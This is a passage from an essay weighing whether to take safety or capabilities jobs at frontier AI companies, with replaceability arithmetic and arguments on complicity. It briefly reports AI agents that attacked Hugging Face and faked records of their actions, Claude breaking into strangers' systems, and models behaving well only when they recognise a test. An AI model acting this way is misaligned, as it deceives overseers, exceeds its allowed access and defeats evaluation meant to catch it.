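All these estimates assume that people do the research, which is less and less true. According to Zvi, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained in October 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, found it strange how little programming he still did. On Zvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI with ever less human help, and the company says it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this.

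Alignment research speeds up capabilities more directly when agents do the company's research. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face faked part of the record of their actions. An agent that does this is dangerous and also a bad research assistant, because nobody can rely on its results. Fixing this behavior makes the agent safer and lets the company give it more experiments. Good monitoring has the same two effects, since managers will let monitored agents work unattended for longer. Human feedback took five years to go from a simulated backflip in 2017 to a popular product, whereas a fix to an agent can speed up the company's own research the week it arrives.

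Automation may also help capabilities work more than safety work. Capabilities researchers often have a clear score to improve, such as the share of coding problems a model solves, while safety researchers often have to decide what would count as success. In November, Zvi noted in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks. If this persists, each better model will widen the gap between the two kinds of work. A person who makes agents good at safety research in particular can then help close the gap, but a general improvement in research agents would not.

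An ordinary engineer's own labour now counts for less. If agents write most of the code, whether one programmer takes the job makes little difference to the pace. It still matters who decides which experiments the agents run and how many chips they get, so the candidate should ask what she would be directing. A safety researcher with 500 agents and a budget to match may achieve more than a whole team could two years ago, but she may also do more harm if her results mostly improve the next model's capabilities.

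Nobody knows how soon this will dominate. According to Zvi, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made an intelligence explosion in 2027 his baseline scenario after METR reported on Anthropic's acceleration in November. Zvi thinks many people have since revised their forecasts too far. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". If that happened, even a small speed-up would be harmful, because each week saved would leave one less week for checking.

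### How an employee lends her reputation

People outside a company can't watch its safety work, so they judge it partly by who is willing to do it. A respected researcher who joins gives them a reason to trust the company. This is useful if the company deserves the trust, but if it doesn't, she helps it avoid criticism, hire people and win arguments it should lose.

David Robinson directly lent OpenAI his credibility by leading the writing of the safety reports it published with each major launch, including Astra's. He resigned in October 2026, saying that companies like his weren't being nearly careful enough, according to Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. The Astra report did not hide the problems, and Zvi thinks it was alarming to anyone who read it properly. But far more people know that OpenAI publishes long safety reports than read them, so even an honest report can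 reassure people about a company its author finds careless.

How much a researcher helps the company's reputation depends on who is judging the company. An engineer choosing between job offers may care a great deal that a researcher she admires works there, while a bank buying a chatbot may never have heard of him.

### Recruits

Frontier developers worry about what potential staff think of them. Wiblin says companies are scared that their employees will decide they work for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. Anthropic lists the loss of key staff among the business risks in its prospectus. Its reputation may also help it recruit. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology workers, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. But Anthropic was also growing very fast and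 giving staff valuable shares, so the figure doesn't show how many engineers came because of its attitude to safety.

Experiments in other industries can separate an employer's reputation from its pay. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016), Vanessa Burbano hired people through two online marketplaces, Amazon Mechanical Turk and Elance. She told a random group of potential workers about the employer's social responsibility and told the others only about the job. Workers who got the message asked for less money on both sites, and on Elance their bids for the same job were 44% lower. The best workers were willing to give up the most pay.

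Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up a real data-entry firm for *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019). They varied the pay they offered to more than 1,100 job seekers and how they described the work. Describing the work as socially oriented brought in 25% more applicants, about the same effect as raising the pay by 36%. The people it attracted also worked faster and more accurately.

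Even a fraction of this benefit would be worth a lot to frontier developers, because their best researchers are so expensive. It would also help capabilities work, since an engineer drawn in by the company's reputation for safety may spend her days training larger models. The two downsides in the fourth premise are therefore connected.

The comparison has large gaps, however. These workers were choosing short, low-paid jobs with a firm they knew almost nothing about, so one message could change their whole view of it, whereas an AI researcher has followed the companies for years and has friends at several of them. The experiments also tested an employer's description of itself, and nobody has measured the effect of one more safety researcher joining. A well-known scientist might sway dozens of applicants, while the fortieth member of an alignment team probably sways a few friends.

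A company's good reputation may also affect employees after they join. In another experiment, List and Fatemeh Momeni (2017) found that 24% more workers cheated on their main task when their employer did good works, perhaps because they felt they had already done their share. Nobody has tested whether a respected safety team makes the people building models feel less responsible for what they build, but a candidate could ask them who they think is in charge of safety.

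### Lawmakers

The evidence about lawmakers is weaker, because researchers can't randomly assign a company's reputation to them. It consists mostly of cases in which a company used its safety work to make an argument. Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude had broken into strangers' systems were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence that the model had the wrong goals. According to thezvi, it later withdrew that interpretation. A company without alignment researchers would have had much less standing to offer such an interpretation. Wiblin was particularly disappointed by Anthropic's weak draft bill because the company markets itself as the developer that wants regulation.

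Safety staff can also provide evidence that leads to stricter laws. *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, from the newsletter AI Central, reports that in September the sponsors of a Senate bill on AI developers' duties cited Anthropic's disclosure that its models had assisted in weapons research. That week Anthropic had published a 154-page report on misuse of its models. The article questions the result because large companies can afford the audits and legal departments that the proposals would require, while those who release free models often can't.

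Max von Thun, who directs the Open Markets Institute's European branch, told Tom's Hardware that many views about AI safety are sincere, but that the companies also have a commercial interest in strict rules because cheaper Chinese models threaten their position. John Thickstun of Cornell University goes further in the Hindustan Times article *When AI companies sell models and fear, read between the lines*. He says OpenAI's talk of danger is primarily public relations, meant to convey that its technology is powerful and deserves large investments and special treatment by regulators.

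*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives good evidence that AI companies' warnings about AI's dangers are more than a sales technique. It cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without ties to companies, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. Company leaders also gave the same warnings before they had companies. But a sincere warning can still be profitable, and it persuades people largely because the staff are sincere. Someone considering a public-facing safety role should therefore look at which laws the company supports, since legislators may take her concern about the danger as support for those laws.

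### Investors and customers

Anthropic used its safety reputation to attract investors early on. Carlsmith sees at least some evidence that early investors thought the company was committed to not pushing the frontier. Some of its public statements suggested such reluctance, and he finds it plausible that they raised its credibility with investors and with people worried about safety. Anthropic now builds some of the most capable models in the world. Carlsmith distinguishes breaking a promise from being genuinely reluctant and later abandoning that reluctance, and he thinks Anthropic made sacrifices to hold back. The distinction is fair to the company's leaders, but in either case, people who joined or invested because of the early impression got a different company from the one they expected.

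By the time Anthropic sold shares to the public, safety had become both a selling point and a business risk. The founders told investors in a letter that theirs was "a deeply values-driven organization", while 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages described risks. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that failing to manage AI safety could damage its brand and business. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said Anthropic wanted investors to pay for a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that safety might not keep up.

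A prospectus has to disclose risks, so its length shows little about what investors value. Zvi noticed that Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and tried to sound as much like a normal company as it could. This suggests that its leaders thought investors wanted safety that protects the brand and might be put off by safety that costs money. Safety staff who prevent embarrassing accidents provide the first kind, but staff who might one day ask for a year's delay don't appear to attract investors much.

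According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei told Fortune in 2025 that businesses prefer models they can easily control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster. If he is right, customers pay for a good deal of alignment work, which makes that work easier to fund and less likely to depend on one idealistic employee. But customers can only reward what they notice, and while they will notice a chatbot that invents a legal case, they won't notice one that behaves well because it has recognised that it is being tested.

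Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026 shows how hard it is to separate conscience from publicity. The company said the model was too dangerous for general release and gave roughly 50 organisations access so they could repair their software. Mint's *The Frankenstein problem is old hat* argues that this brought Anthropic publicity that money can't buy, but also cost it revenue. The columnist concludes that Amodei probably meant what he said, that the danger was probably real and that the company benefited anyway. The staff who found the danger did useful work that also made their employer look skilled and careful.

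### Ethics staff at technology companies

Before frontier developers had large safety teams, many technology companies hired people to look after ethics. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed such people for *Owning Ethics* (2019) and called them "ethics owners". They found that the job pulled ethics owners towards the industry's beliefs that clever people can judge for themselves what is right, that technical problems have technical solutions and that the market sets the limits of what is possible. An ethics owner who wants results has to present her concerns in these terms. She may end up designing a checklist that engineers can complete without changing the product, and the company can truthfully say it has an ethics process.

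*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali and colleagues, reported much the same four years later, based on interviews with people whose job was to bring ethics into AI products. Companies had adopted principles, but these often had little connection with what the teams did. Launch dates took priority over ethical concerns. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and fairness and harm were hard to turn into targets. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships ethics workers relied on. People who raised problems took a personal risk, especially those from marginalised groups.

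These studies explain how a company can gain a reputation for ethics from sincere, hard-working people who have little effect. Nobody has to plan it. The company publishes its principles and the names of the team, but outsiders don't see the meeting where it decides to put the launch date first.

Interviews can't show how common this is, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk. Frontier safety staff also have some advantages over the ethics owners, because they can often produce a test result, and a model that breaks into other companies' computers gets more attention from executives than a principle about fairness did. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, failed tests that a launch depended on. Safety staff who work on dangers that nobody can yet measure are in much the same position as the people in these studies, and they have the most reason to worry that the company will gain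 more from their title than from their work.

### The pull towards the companies

The harm discussed so far is that outsiders trust a company too much. Raymond Douglas thinks the companies also change how the people who are supposed to criticise them behave. *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (Douglas, 2026) distinguishes an inside game of building trust with the companies and seeking compromises from an outside game of public pressure. A movement needs some of each, but nobody assigns people to the two, so they follow local incentives, which he thinks draw too many of them into the inside game. Junior safety researchers, for instance, hesitate more than they should to criticise frontier developers.

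Douglas's first example is Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder of AI safety. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, one of its biggest grants, and got a seat on OpenAI's board. Douglas says it has never directly funded campaigns for a pause. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, and the head of its worldview investigations, Carlsmith, later joined Anthropic. Constellation, a shared workplace for safety groups in Berkeley, has many offices for people who work at AI companies, and Douglas understands that it once withdrew MIRI's access because MIRI was too confrontational. He has heard of people applying to safety fellowships mainly because they expect a fast route to a job at a frontier developer.

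Several of these examples are impressions or secondhand reports, as Douglas makes clear, and there are counterexamples. METR works inside Anthropic and still criticised its risk report in public, and 80,000 Hours encourages people to be a nuisance to AI companies despite its funding from Coefficient Giving. Douglas's main point is still plausible without the disputed details. A young researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic in two years has a reason to keep quiet now, even if Anthropic never asks her to.

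Money tied to AI companies may soon have more influence on nonprofits. Douglas expects a huge wave of donations from Anthropic employees and the OpenAI Foundation. According to Zvi, Anthropic's staff have pledged so many shares to charity that the company created a special class of stock whose votes are allocated almost entirely in proportion to these pledges. A nonprofit that depends on such gifts would lose income if Anthropic's share price fell, so it would have a financial stake in the company even if no donor ever told it what to write.

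AI safety researchers and AI companies were already close in 2022, when Alexander, in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists going to the same parties as members of one "fossil fuel community". Some of the largest safety teams then worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies doing most to make AI more powerful. Since then, more safety researchers have gathered at Anthropic.

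*Have we already lost?*, an essay published in April 2026, expresses regret that the AI safety community no longer really exists independently of Anthropic. It grants that a plan in which Anthropic wins and then uses its lead to pursue safer methods might require this. The danger is that everyone would share the company's mistakes. If Anthropic were wrong about an important question, or let profit and status influence its reasoning, there would be few capable people elsewhere to notice.

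Carlsmith similarly worries that concentrating talent at Anthropic encourages people to think alike, makes them less willing to speak out against the company, and wastes talent that might do more good spread across nonprofits, governments and other companies. Concentration also lets colleagues with the same aims help one another. He thought his own work on Claude's character would be notably more valuable at Anthropic than elsewhere, and accepted that he was adding to the problem. Few candidates have such a specific reason to join. For someone whose skills would be equally useful at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a government institute, the concentration is an argument against choosing Anthropic, even if she trusts it most.

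### Stating disagreements in public

An employee can limit what her employer gains from her reputation by saying publicly how far she supports it. When Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, he wrote that he did endorse the company to some extent, because he felt better about its attitude to safety than about some competitors'. He also wrote that he was more worried about misalignment than he thought most of Anthropic was, might push harder for regulation, and would not feel obliged to defend the company's conduct. He thought it was bad that Anthropic had once used secret agreements to stop departing staff from criticising it.

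One commenter couldn't believe that Carlsmith's post, which read to them like a full case against working at Anthropic, ended with him going there. Another found him so thoughtful and earnest that the post made them feel good about the move. Both learned about his views from the disclaimer, but it may have strengthened the endorsement for the second reader, because someone who openly admits an employer's drawbacks and joins anyway can be more persuasive than an enthusiast.

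Safety staff may also improve the company's reputation, even when they warn about AI. Hubinger wrote in September that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within a decade, according to Mint. His statement helped bring the danger to public attention. It also showed that Anthropic lets senior staff say such things, which reflects well on the company, and people who share Thickstun's view would add that it made the technology sound powerful. Criticising the technology in general harms an employer less than criticising its own decisions, so a statement meant to limit an endorsement of the company has to include some criticism of those decisions.

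Speaking out is harder from inside a company. Zvi writes that Palisade Research's interviews about extinction risk were mostly with former employees, because companies discourage current ones from talking about it. The discouragement is mainly cultural, but some staff lack permission, especially at Anthropic. Carlsmith negotiated the freedom to write about most subjects without approval, but he still expected informal pressure, lack of time and the extra scrutiny that comes with the job to hold him back a little. Many of the facts behind an employee's most serious disagreements would also be confidential. If she learns that a safety test was rushed, she may be unable to say so, and the public will know only her earlier, milder criticisms.

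The method works best for people who had readers before they took the job. A junior engineer who posts her reservations online may reach a hundred people, while the company's careers page reaches everyone who applies. But hardly anyone trusts Anthropic or OpenAI more because she works there, so she has much less to correct. Established researchers have a reputation that the company wants and an audience for their reservations, but they have to restate those reservations when the company changes. Carlsmith, for example, published his in November 2025, three months before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

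## Comparing the job with the alternatives

A candidate who has estimated how she would affect safety, capabilities work and the company's reputation still has to ask what would happen if she turned the job down. The company would probably hire someone else, and she would do other work. Either fact can matter more than how good she is at the job.

### Why replacement cuts both ways

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, imagines a graduate called Sophie who saves ten lives a week by working for a charity. If she had turned the job down, the charity would have hired someone slightly less efficient, who might have saved nine. Her decision to take the job therefore saves one additional life a week, even though she directly saves ten.

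Subtracting what the runner-up for a job would have done also makes harmful work look better. An engineer who would bring a developer's next model forward by ten days may tell himself that the runner-up would have brought it forward by nine. Anyone who accepts this excuse for a capabilities job must accept that it also removes most of the value of a safety job.

80,000 Hours promoted the idea of replaceability in its early years and later apologised for how it had done so. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it admitted that it had sometimes given a misleadingly simple version and used it as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. It feared that it had also put people off good jobs, including some at 80,000 Hours. It still thought the logic was sound, and said it had always been highly uncertain how much to subtract from a worker's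 apparent impact. Even if a worker's real effect is half of what it appears to be, a job that appears extremely harmful would still do a great deal of harm.

One reason for doubt is that a company that can't get its first choice may leave the post empty. The candidate may also be much better than the runner-up, since organisations often say they find it hard to hire. If she takes the job, the runner-up takes another, where he may displace a third person, who displaces a fourth. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the Iteration Effect and argues that a proper analysis has to follow the whole chain.

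In its later career review, 80,000 Hours adds that an offer is evidence that the candidate would do the work better than the next person. This strengthens the case for taking a safety job but weakens the case for taking a harmful one, because a more able engineer would do more harm than the replacement. The organisation also thinks there is a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work oneself, even when someone else would do it anyway. In its 2015 example, a hitman is about to shoot someone, and it would still be wrong to shoot the victim a moment earlier.

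80,000 Hours suggests asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. An applicant for a safety role could ask how long the post has been open and whether an earlier search failed. If the manager says the work would wait until spring, the possibility that someone else would fill the role hardly reduces the applicant's impact.

### A formula with invented numbers

A short formula can keep track of these effects:

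net effect = (s1 − c1 − l1) − p(s2 − c2 − l2) + p·r − o

Here s is how much a person in the job improves safety, c is how much they add to capabilities work, and l is the harm done by lending the company their reputation. The number 1 marks the candidate and 2 the replacement. p is the chance that the company would fill the post without the candidate. If she accepts, the replacement does r units of good elsewhere, and she gives up the good she would have done outside, o. A positive result favours taking the job.

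The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the candidate would add 10 units of safety, but do 3 units of harm by advancing capabilities and 2 by lending the company her reputation, for a net benefit of 5. Her replacement would add 7 units and do the same harm, for a net benefit of 2. The company has a 90% chance of filling the post without her, so accepting the job displaces an expected 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 units. It also frees the replacement for other work worth 3 units, which adds an expected 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Her best outside job is worth 6. The net effect of accepting is 5 − 1.8 + 2.7 − 6 = −0.1, so the two choices are almost equal.

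The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Candidate in the job | Replacement's work lost | Replacement's work elsewhere | Outside job given up | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | −1.8 | +2.7 | −6 | −0.1 |
| A weaker outside job (o = 3) | 5 | −1.8 | +2.7 | −3 | 2.9 |
| A well-known critic joins (l1 = 5) | 2 | −1.8 | +2.7 | −6 | −3.1 |
| A replacement who cares little about safety (s2 = 1) | 5 | +3.6 | +2.7 | −6 | 5.3 |

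The candidate's safety work is worth 10 in every row, yet the answer changes from a clear no to a clear yes. Two people equally good at the job can therefore be right to make opposite decisions, because one has a better offer from a nonprofit or a name that would help the company's public image. A candidate who spends weeks estimating how useful her research would be, and only an afternoon looking at other jobs, is spending too little time on the alternatives.

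The last row, which looks like the best case for going inside, is too generous because a replacement who cares little about safety probably wouldn't do 3 units of good elsewhere. If r falls to 0, the net effect drops from 5.3 to 2.6. The candidate should also wonder why the company's second choice cares so little about safety. Perhaps the managers weren't looking for someone who cares about it, in which case her own 10 may be too hopeful.

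A high chance of replacement doesn't always count against accepting. If the company could find nobody else, the original total would be 5 − 6 = −1, which is slightly worse than −0.1. In this example the replacement would do more good elsewhere than in the job, so taking it does a little good by freeing him for other work. If he had nothing better to do, a high chance of replacement would count against accepting. Following Todd's chain further would usually shrink r, because somebody else might have done the replacement's other job nearly as well, and it would usually shrink o for the same reason.

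### Uncertain signs and rare outcomes

The formula treats capabilities work as a harm, but people who want a careful company to lead would count some of it as a benefit. Changing c1 and c2 from harms of 3 to benefits of 3 raises the original total only from −0.1 to 0.5, because the replacement would have helped the company just as much. If the chance of filling the post were 50%, the same change would raise the total from −0.5 to 2.5. Candidates therefore need to take a view on the argument about speed mainly if the company would struggle to replace them.

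The sign of s is uncertain too. If Joe Rogero of MIRI is right that most safety work at the companies provides an excuse for building the next model, s1 could be negative for many jobs, and someone who did the job better than the replacement would do more harm. This uncertainty doesn't show up in an average. A candidate who thinks her work is equally likely to be worth 30 or −10 should enter 10, the same as someone confident of 10, but she has far more reason to investigate before she accepts.

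Rare events cause a different problem. Most of a job's value might come from a small chance of being in the right meeting when a model starts to behave dangerously. If the job has a 1% chance of doing 1,000 units of good and otherwise achieves nothing, the average is still 10. But if the true chance is 0.3%, the average is 3 and the total for the job falls from −0.1 to −7.1. Nobody has enough experience of such meetings to tell 1% from 0.3%. The job's harms may be just as uneven, since most of the harm from capabilities work could come from a single model that nobody should have trained.

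### Skills for later work

Employees can keep using what they learn after they leave the job, but the formula doesn't count this. 80,000 Hours thinks that early in a career, what a person learns can matter more than what they achieve in the job, because junior staff achieve less and have longer to use what they learn.

The value of this training depends on how long the work will still matter. Suppose two years at a company would improve someone's later work by 3 units a year. The training is worth 30 units if she then has ten years in which the work matters, which would outweigh almost everything in the table, but only 3 if she has one. A post at a government institute or a testing nonprofit also teaches useful skills, so only the difference between the jobs counts.

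An employee could come to take the risks less seriously because her colleagues do, without having heard a good argument for it. Governments and independent evaluators might also hesitate to hire her after she leaves, especially if she still owns shares in the company. A person who hopes to use a company job as training for independent oversight should check that the overseers would want to hire her afterwards.

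Carlsmith had an unusually specific reason to value what he would learn at Anthropic, because he had spent much of the previous year writing a high-level plan for aligning advanced AI. He wanted to see what it would take to carry out the plan and what it was missing. He wasn't sure that Anthropic was the best place for him, but thought it likely enough to be worth finding out. MacAskill similarly suggests trying a career for a year or two when switching back is easy. A trial period at an AI company is easiest to reverse for people who aren't well known. A famous critic adds to the company's credibility as soon as it announces that she has joined, and she can't fully undo that by leaving.

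The same reasoning leads some people to consider capabilities jobs. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours said that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021. The adviser argued that one more person would add only 1/6,000 to the field, while the skills that person gained could do much more for safety. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people can use it to justify unethical acts, but it doesn't claim the argument is always wrong. The fraction is misleading because only a small part of those 6,000 people train the largest models, so a strong engineer at a frontier developer adds far more than an average author does. And 600 safety-minded people who each consider their own contribution negligible would together add 10% to the field.

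### George and the weapons laboratory

Some moral objections would remain even if all these numbers were known. The best-known example comes from Bernard Williams's half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a debate about the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. Williams describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George refuses because he opposes them. The older man answers that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the next candidate has no such scruples and would pursue the research more zealously.

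George should accept the job under the formula, since his slowness would benefit the world and his salary would benefit his family. Williams thinks this is wrong. He argues that each person is specially responsible for what he himself does, as opposed to what others do. A person builds his life around some of his commitments, such as opposing a kind of weapon. If a theory requires him to drop such a commitment whenever other people's plans change the sum, his actions are no longer really his own. Williams calls this a literal attack on his integrity.

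Including George's misery in the calculation doesn't help. If taking the job were best, a consistent utilitarian would see his guilt as a mistake and should give it little or no weight. And once George treats his objection as an unpleasant feeling to weigh against a salary, he has already stopped believing that the work is wrong.

George's job is most like a capabilities job taken by someone who opposes the technology but plans to do the work less eagerly than the next person would. A safety role is different because the employee's task is to prevent harm, as if the laboratory had asked George to make sure that no pathogen escaped. Whether he could accept that job with integrity would depend on his commitments. If he cared most about keeping people safe from these weapons, the job might express that commitment. But if he had spent years trying to close the laboratory, he would be helping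 it to stay open. A researcher who wants AI to go well and a campaigner who wants the companies to stop could therefore both be right, even if one accepted a safety role and the other refused it.

Williams thought that other considerations can sometimes outweigh a person's commitments. In his companion example, a traveller called Jim comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty people. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim kills one himself. Williams supposes that Jim should probably do it, though he denies that this is obvious. He also concedes that examples like George's leave out other options. Most people with an offer from Anthropic or OpenAI have more choices than George, so they are under less pressure to accept. For example, a researcher who can earn a good living at a nonprofit can support her children without compromising her principles.

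### MacAskill's defence of controversial careers

MacAskill uses replacement to defend taking a morally controversial job and giving much of the pay to charity. He asks what Sophie should do if an oil or chemicals company offers her a well-paid engineering job. If she refuses, someone else will take it, and that person will emit at least as much carbon dioxide. If she accepts, nobody is worse off and the people her donations help are better off. The victims of climate change, if they understood all this, would ask her to take the job. MacAskill thinks she is in Jim's position, not George's.

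MacAskill has a second argument, for cases where taking a job changes who is harmed. A trader who speculates on wheat may hurt different poor people from those her replacement would have hurt, so some victims do have a complaint against her. But she doesn't intend the harm, and would choose equally well-paid harmless work if she could find it. MacAskill compares her to someone who bombs a munitions factory to end a war, knowing that some civilians will die. Such an act can be right if the good it does is much greater than the harm, but not if it is only slightly greater.

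He grants that Williams may be right about George, but thinks many apparent conflicts with integrity come from a mistake. A climate campaigner may hate oil companies because she cares about people and the environment. If working for one would protect them better, he says, integrity requires her to revise the hatred. He points to Friedrich Engels, who paid for Karl Marx's research by working at a capitalist firm he detested. An AI researcher could reason the same way about her dislike of frontier developers. But this argument works only if her deepest commitment is to an outcome. If she is instead committed to taking no part in building a technology that could kill everyone, the benefits of taking part don't show that her commitment is mistaken.

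MacAskill's defence suits a safety role better than a capabilities role. A safety employee aims to reduce harm, and any boost she gives the next model is usually a side effect. She also does good through her work as well as her donations. A capabilities researcher can claim that nobody is worse off only if he adds no more to the danger than his replacement would. His job offer suggests that he would add more, because frontier developers pay enormous sums for people they can't find enough of, whereas MacAskill assumes that lucrative careers have plenty of applicants.

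His most striking example, Oskar Schindler, doesn't help the capabilities researcher much either. Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, used the profits to save 1,200 Jews, and deliberately produced less than another manager would have. A researcher who deliberately worked badly would have to deceive his employer for years, and a company that measures his results would soon replace him. Schindler does show that working for a terrible organisation isn't always wrong, but his case is clear because he could count the people he saved, which safety staff can almost never do.

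MacAskill doesn't extend the defence to what he calls reprehensible careers, such as being a hitman or a concentration camp guard. He would probably have put most technology jobs in the milder class. Someone who believes AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future may not put building AI in that class.

### Degrees of complicity

Chiara Lepora, of the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin offer a way to compare jobs without judging each one simply right or wrong. In *On complicity and compromise: a précis* (2017), a summary of their book, they define complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out the wrong together are more than complicit, because their acts are part of the wrong itself. Anyone whose involvement has no effect on the wrong is not complicit in it, even if they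 behave badly in other ways.

The book, *On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013), makes blame depend on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for helping, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. The online summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the relationship as

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

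A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to a robbery but is neither responsible nor to blame for it. Someone who knowingly helps with a wrong can be to blame without sharing the wrongdoer's aims.

If a frontier developer does wrong by exposing everyone to a risk of catastrophe without their consent, the framework gives different results for different employees.

| Factor | Safety role | Capabilities role |
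|---|---|---|
| Badness of the wrong | Very great | Very great |
| Responsibility | High, if she knows the danger and has other offers | High, on the same conditions |
| Contribution | Usually small, but larger if a release depends on her work | Large; the work may be part of the wrong itself |
| Shared purpose | Partial, if she wants the company to succeed safely | Often strong |

Job titles mislead most in the row on contribution. Lepora and Goodin consider how close an act is to the wrong, how hard it is to reverse, and how necessary it is. They also separate people who make a plan from those who only follow it. For example, one scientist might help plan a nuclear bomb while another does a technical job on it for the pay. A safety executive who helps decide how to release a dangerous model is a planner, while a junior engineer on the capabilities side may only be following instructions,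 even though his work goes directly into the model.

How easily an employee could be replaced also affects how much blame she bears. Lepora and Goodin judge how central an act is to a wrong partly by how many of the likely ways the wrong could happen would require that act. An employee whom the company could replace nine times out of ten is less central than one it could never replace, but she still contributes. Similarly, each member of a firing squad is potentially essential even if the other bullets would have killed the victim, because the other guns might have jammed. Blame also depends on a person's contribution multiplied by the badness of the wrong, so a small part in a possible extinction can carry more blame than a large part in an ordinary fraud.

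Blame doesn't settle whether to take the job, however. A review of Mellema's *Complicity and Moral Accountability* points out that people who are still deciding want to know whether an act would be justified, not just excusable afterwards. Lepora and Goodin agree that complicity can be right on balance. Their main example is the refugee camps set up after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The soldiers who had carried out the genocide controlled the camps, used the refugees as human shields and diverted aid to themselves. Humanitarian organisations knew that their food and equipment would strengthen these men. In July, cholera killed more than 80,000 people in one camp in ten days. Lepora and Goodin think that providing medical help at the height of the epidemic was justified, although it made the organisations complicit.

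Safety staff resemble the aid workers in some ways, since they try to protect people from a danger while helping those who control it. The aid workers had a strong defence because they could not reach the refugees in any other way. An employee who could do the same research at a university can't use that defence, even if her formula comes out slightly positive. Lepora and Goodin think that someone who contributes to a wrong for good reasons should still admit her part in it. An alignment researcher who says that her team has nothing to do with the race would not meet that standard.

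### Right jobs at harmful companies

Carlsmith defends the same possibility without a general theory of complicity. He knows several people who work on AI safety at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to do net harm. He still thinks their work does good and that they are right to do it. If he is right about even one of them, the fact that a company does net harm isn't enough on its own to show that a person should refuse a job there, though it remains a strong reason for suspicion.

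His evidence for the moral part is an intuition about people he knows, and people tend to judge their friends' careers kindly. MacAskill's Schindler example, which almost everyone accepts, supports the general principle but doesn't show which jobs at an AI company resemble Schindler's, so a candidate still has to make the case for her own.

Some philosophers think a person should choose as if she were setting a policy for everyone who reasons as she does, because their decisions will tend to match hers. Carlsmith also discusses the difficulty this raises in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by competing, whatever the others do, although all would do better if they all held back. One might argue that Anthropic should therefore stop building frontier models, as it would want every developer to do. Carlsmith replies that some rivals have shown that they would carry on regardless,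 so Anthropic can't treat its own choice as a choice for them.

That reply is less helpful to individual candidates, because safety researchers are much more alike than rival companies are. In the worked example, the replacement would add 7 units of safety, so he probably resembles the candidate and shares her worries. If her reasons for refusing are good, he may refuse for the same reasons, and the effect of her accepting then depends on who would be hired if they both refused. If that person would add only 1 unit and do nothing useful elsewhere, and the company is still 90% likely to fill the post, the net effect of accepting is 2.6. If everyone suitable refuses and the post stays empty, it is −1. Considering the whole group can therefore favour either accepting or refusing, depending on whether the company can do without them.

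Imagining that many candidates accepted reveals costs that are hard to notice in a single decision. One more respected researcher adds little to Anthropic's reputation, but a hundred can make the company look like the obvious place to work on AI safety and leave its critics short of staff. A candidate who would be alarmed if all her peers accepted needs a reason to treat herself as an exception. Carlsmith, for example, could point to his fit for the work on Claude's character.

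A commenter on Carlsmith's post accused him of "tying himself in knots" to justify a job he knew was unconscionable. The commenter found his answers much weaker than the objections he had listed, and complained that he had ignored the option of opposing the companies, for instance as a lobbyist or diplomat working for an international treaty. Another reader replied that Carlsmith probably just disagreed about how strong the arguments were.

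The charge that Carlsmith ignored opposition isn't quite fair, because he discusses the argument for concentrating on restraint and answers that the world also needs progress on making AI safe, which many kinds of pause would be meant to allow. But he says that much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, and he chooses not to explain his thinking about that. In the worked example, halving the value of the outside job turned a near tie into a clear yes. Readers can't check his comparison with outside work the way they can check his arguments about Anthropic, and his decision may have depended on it. Another candidate could guard against the same suspicion by asking someone with no stake in the answer to estimate the value of her best outside job before the company makes an offer.

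## Choosing the company and the terms of employment

A candidate who thinks a job at an AI company could be better than her best alternative still has to decide which company to join and on what terms. The choice of company matters a great deal for some safety roles and very little for others.

### How much depends on the employer

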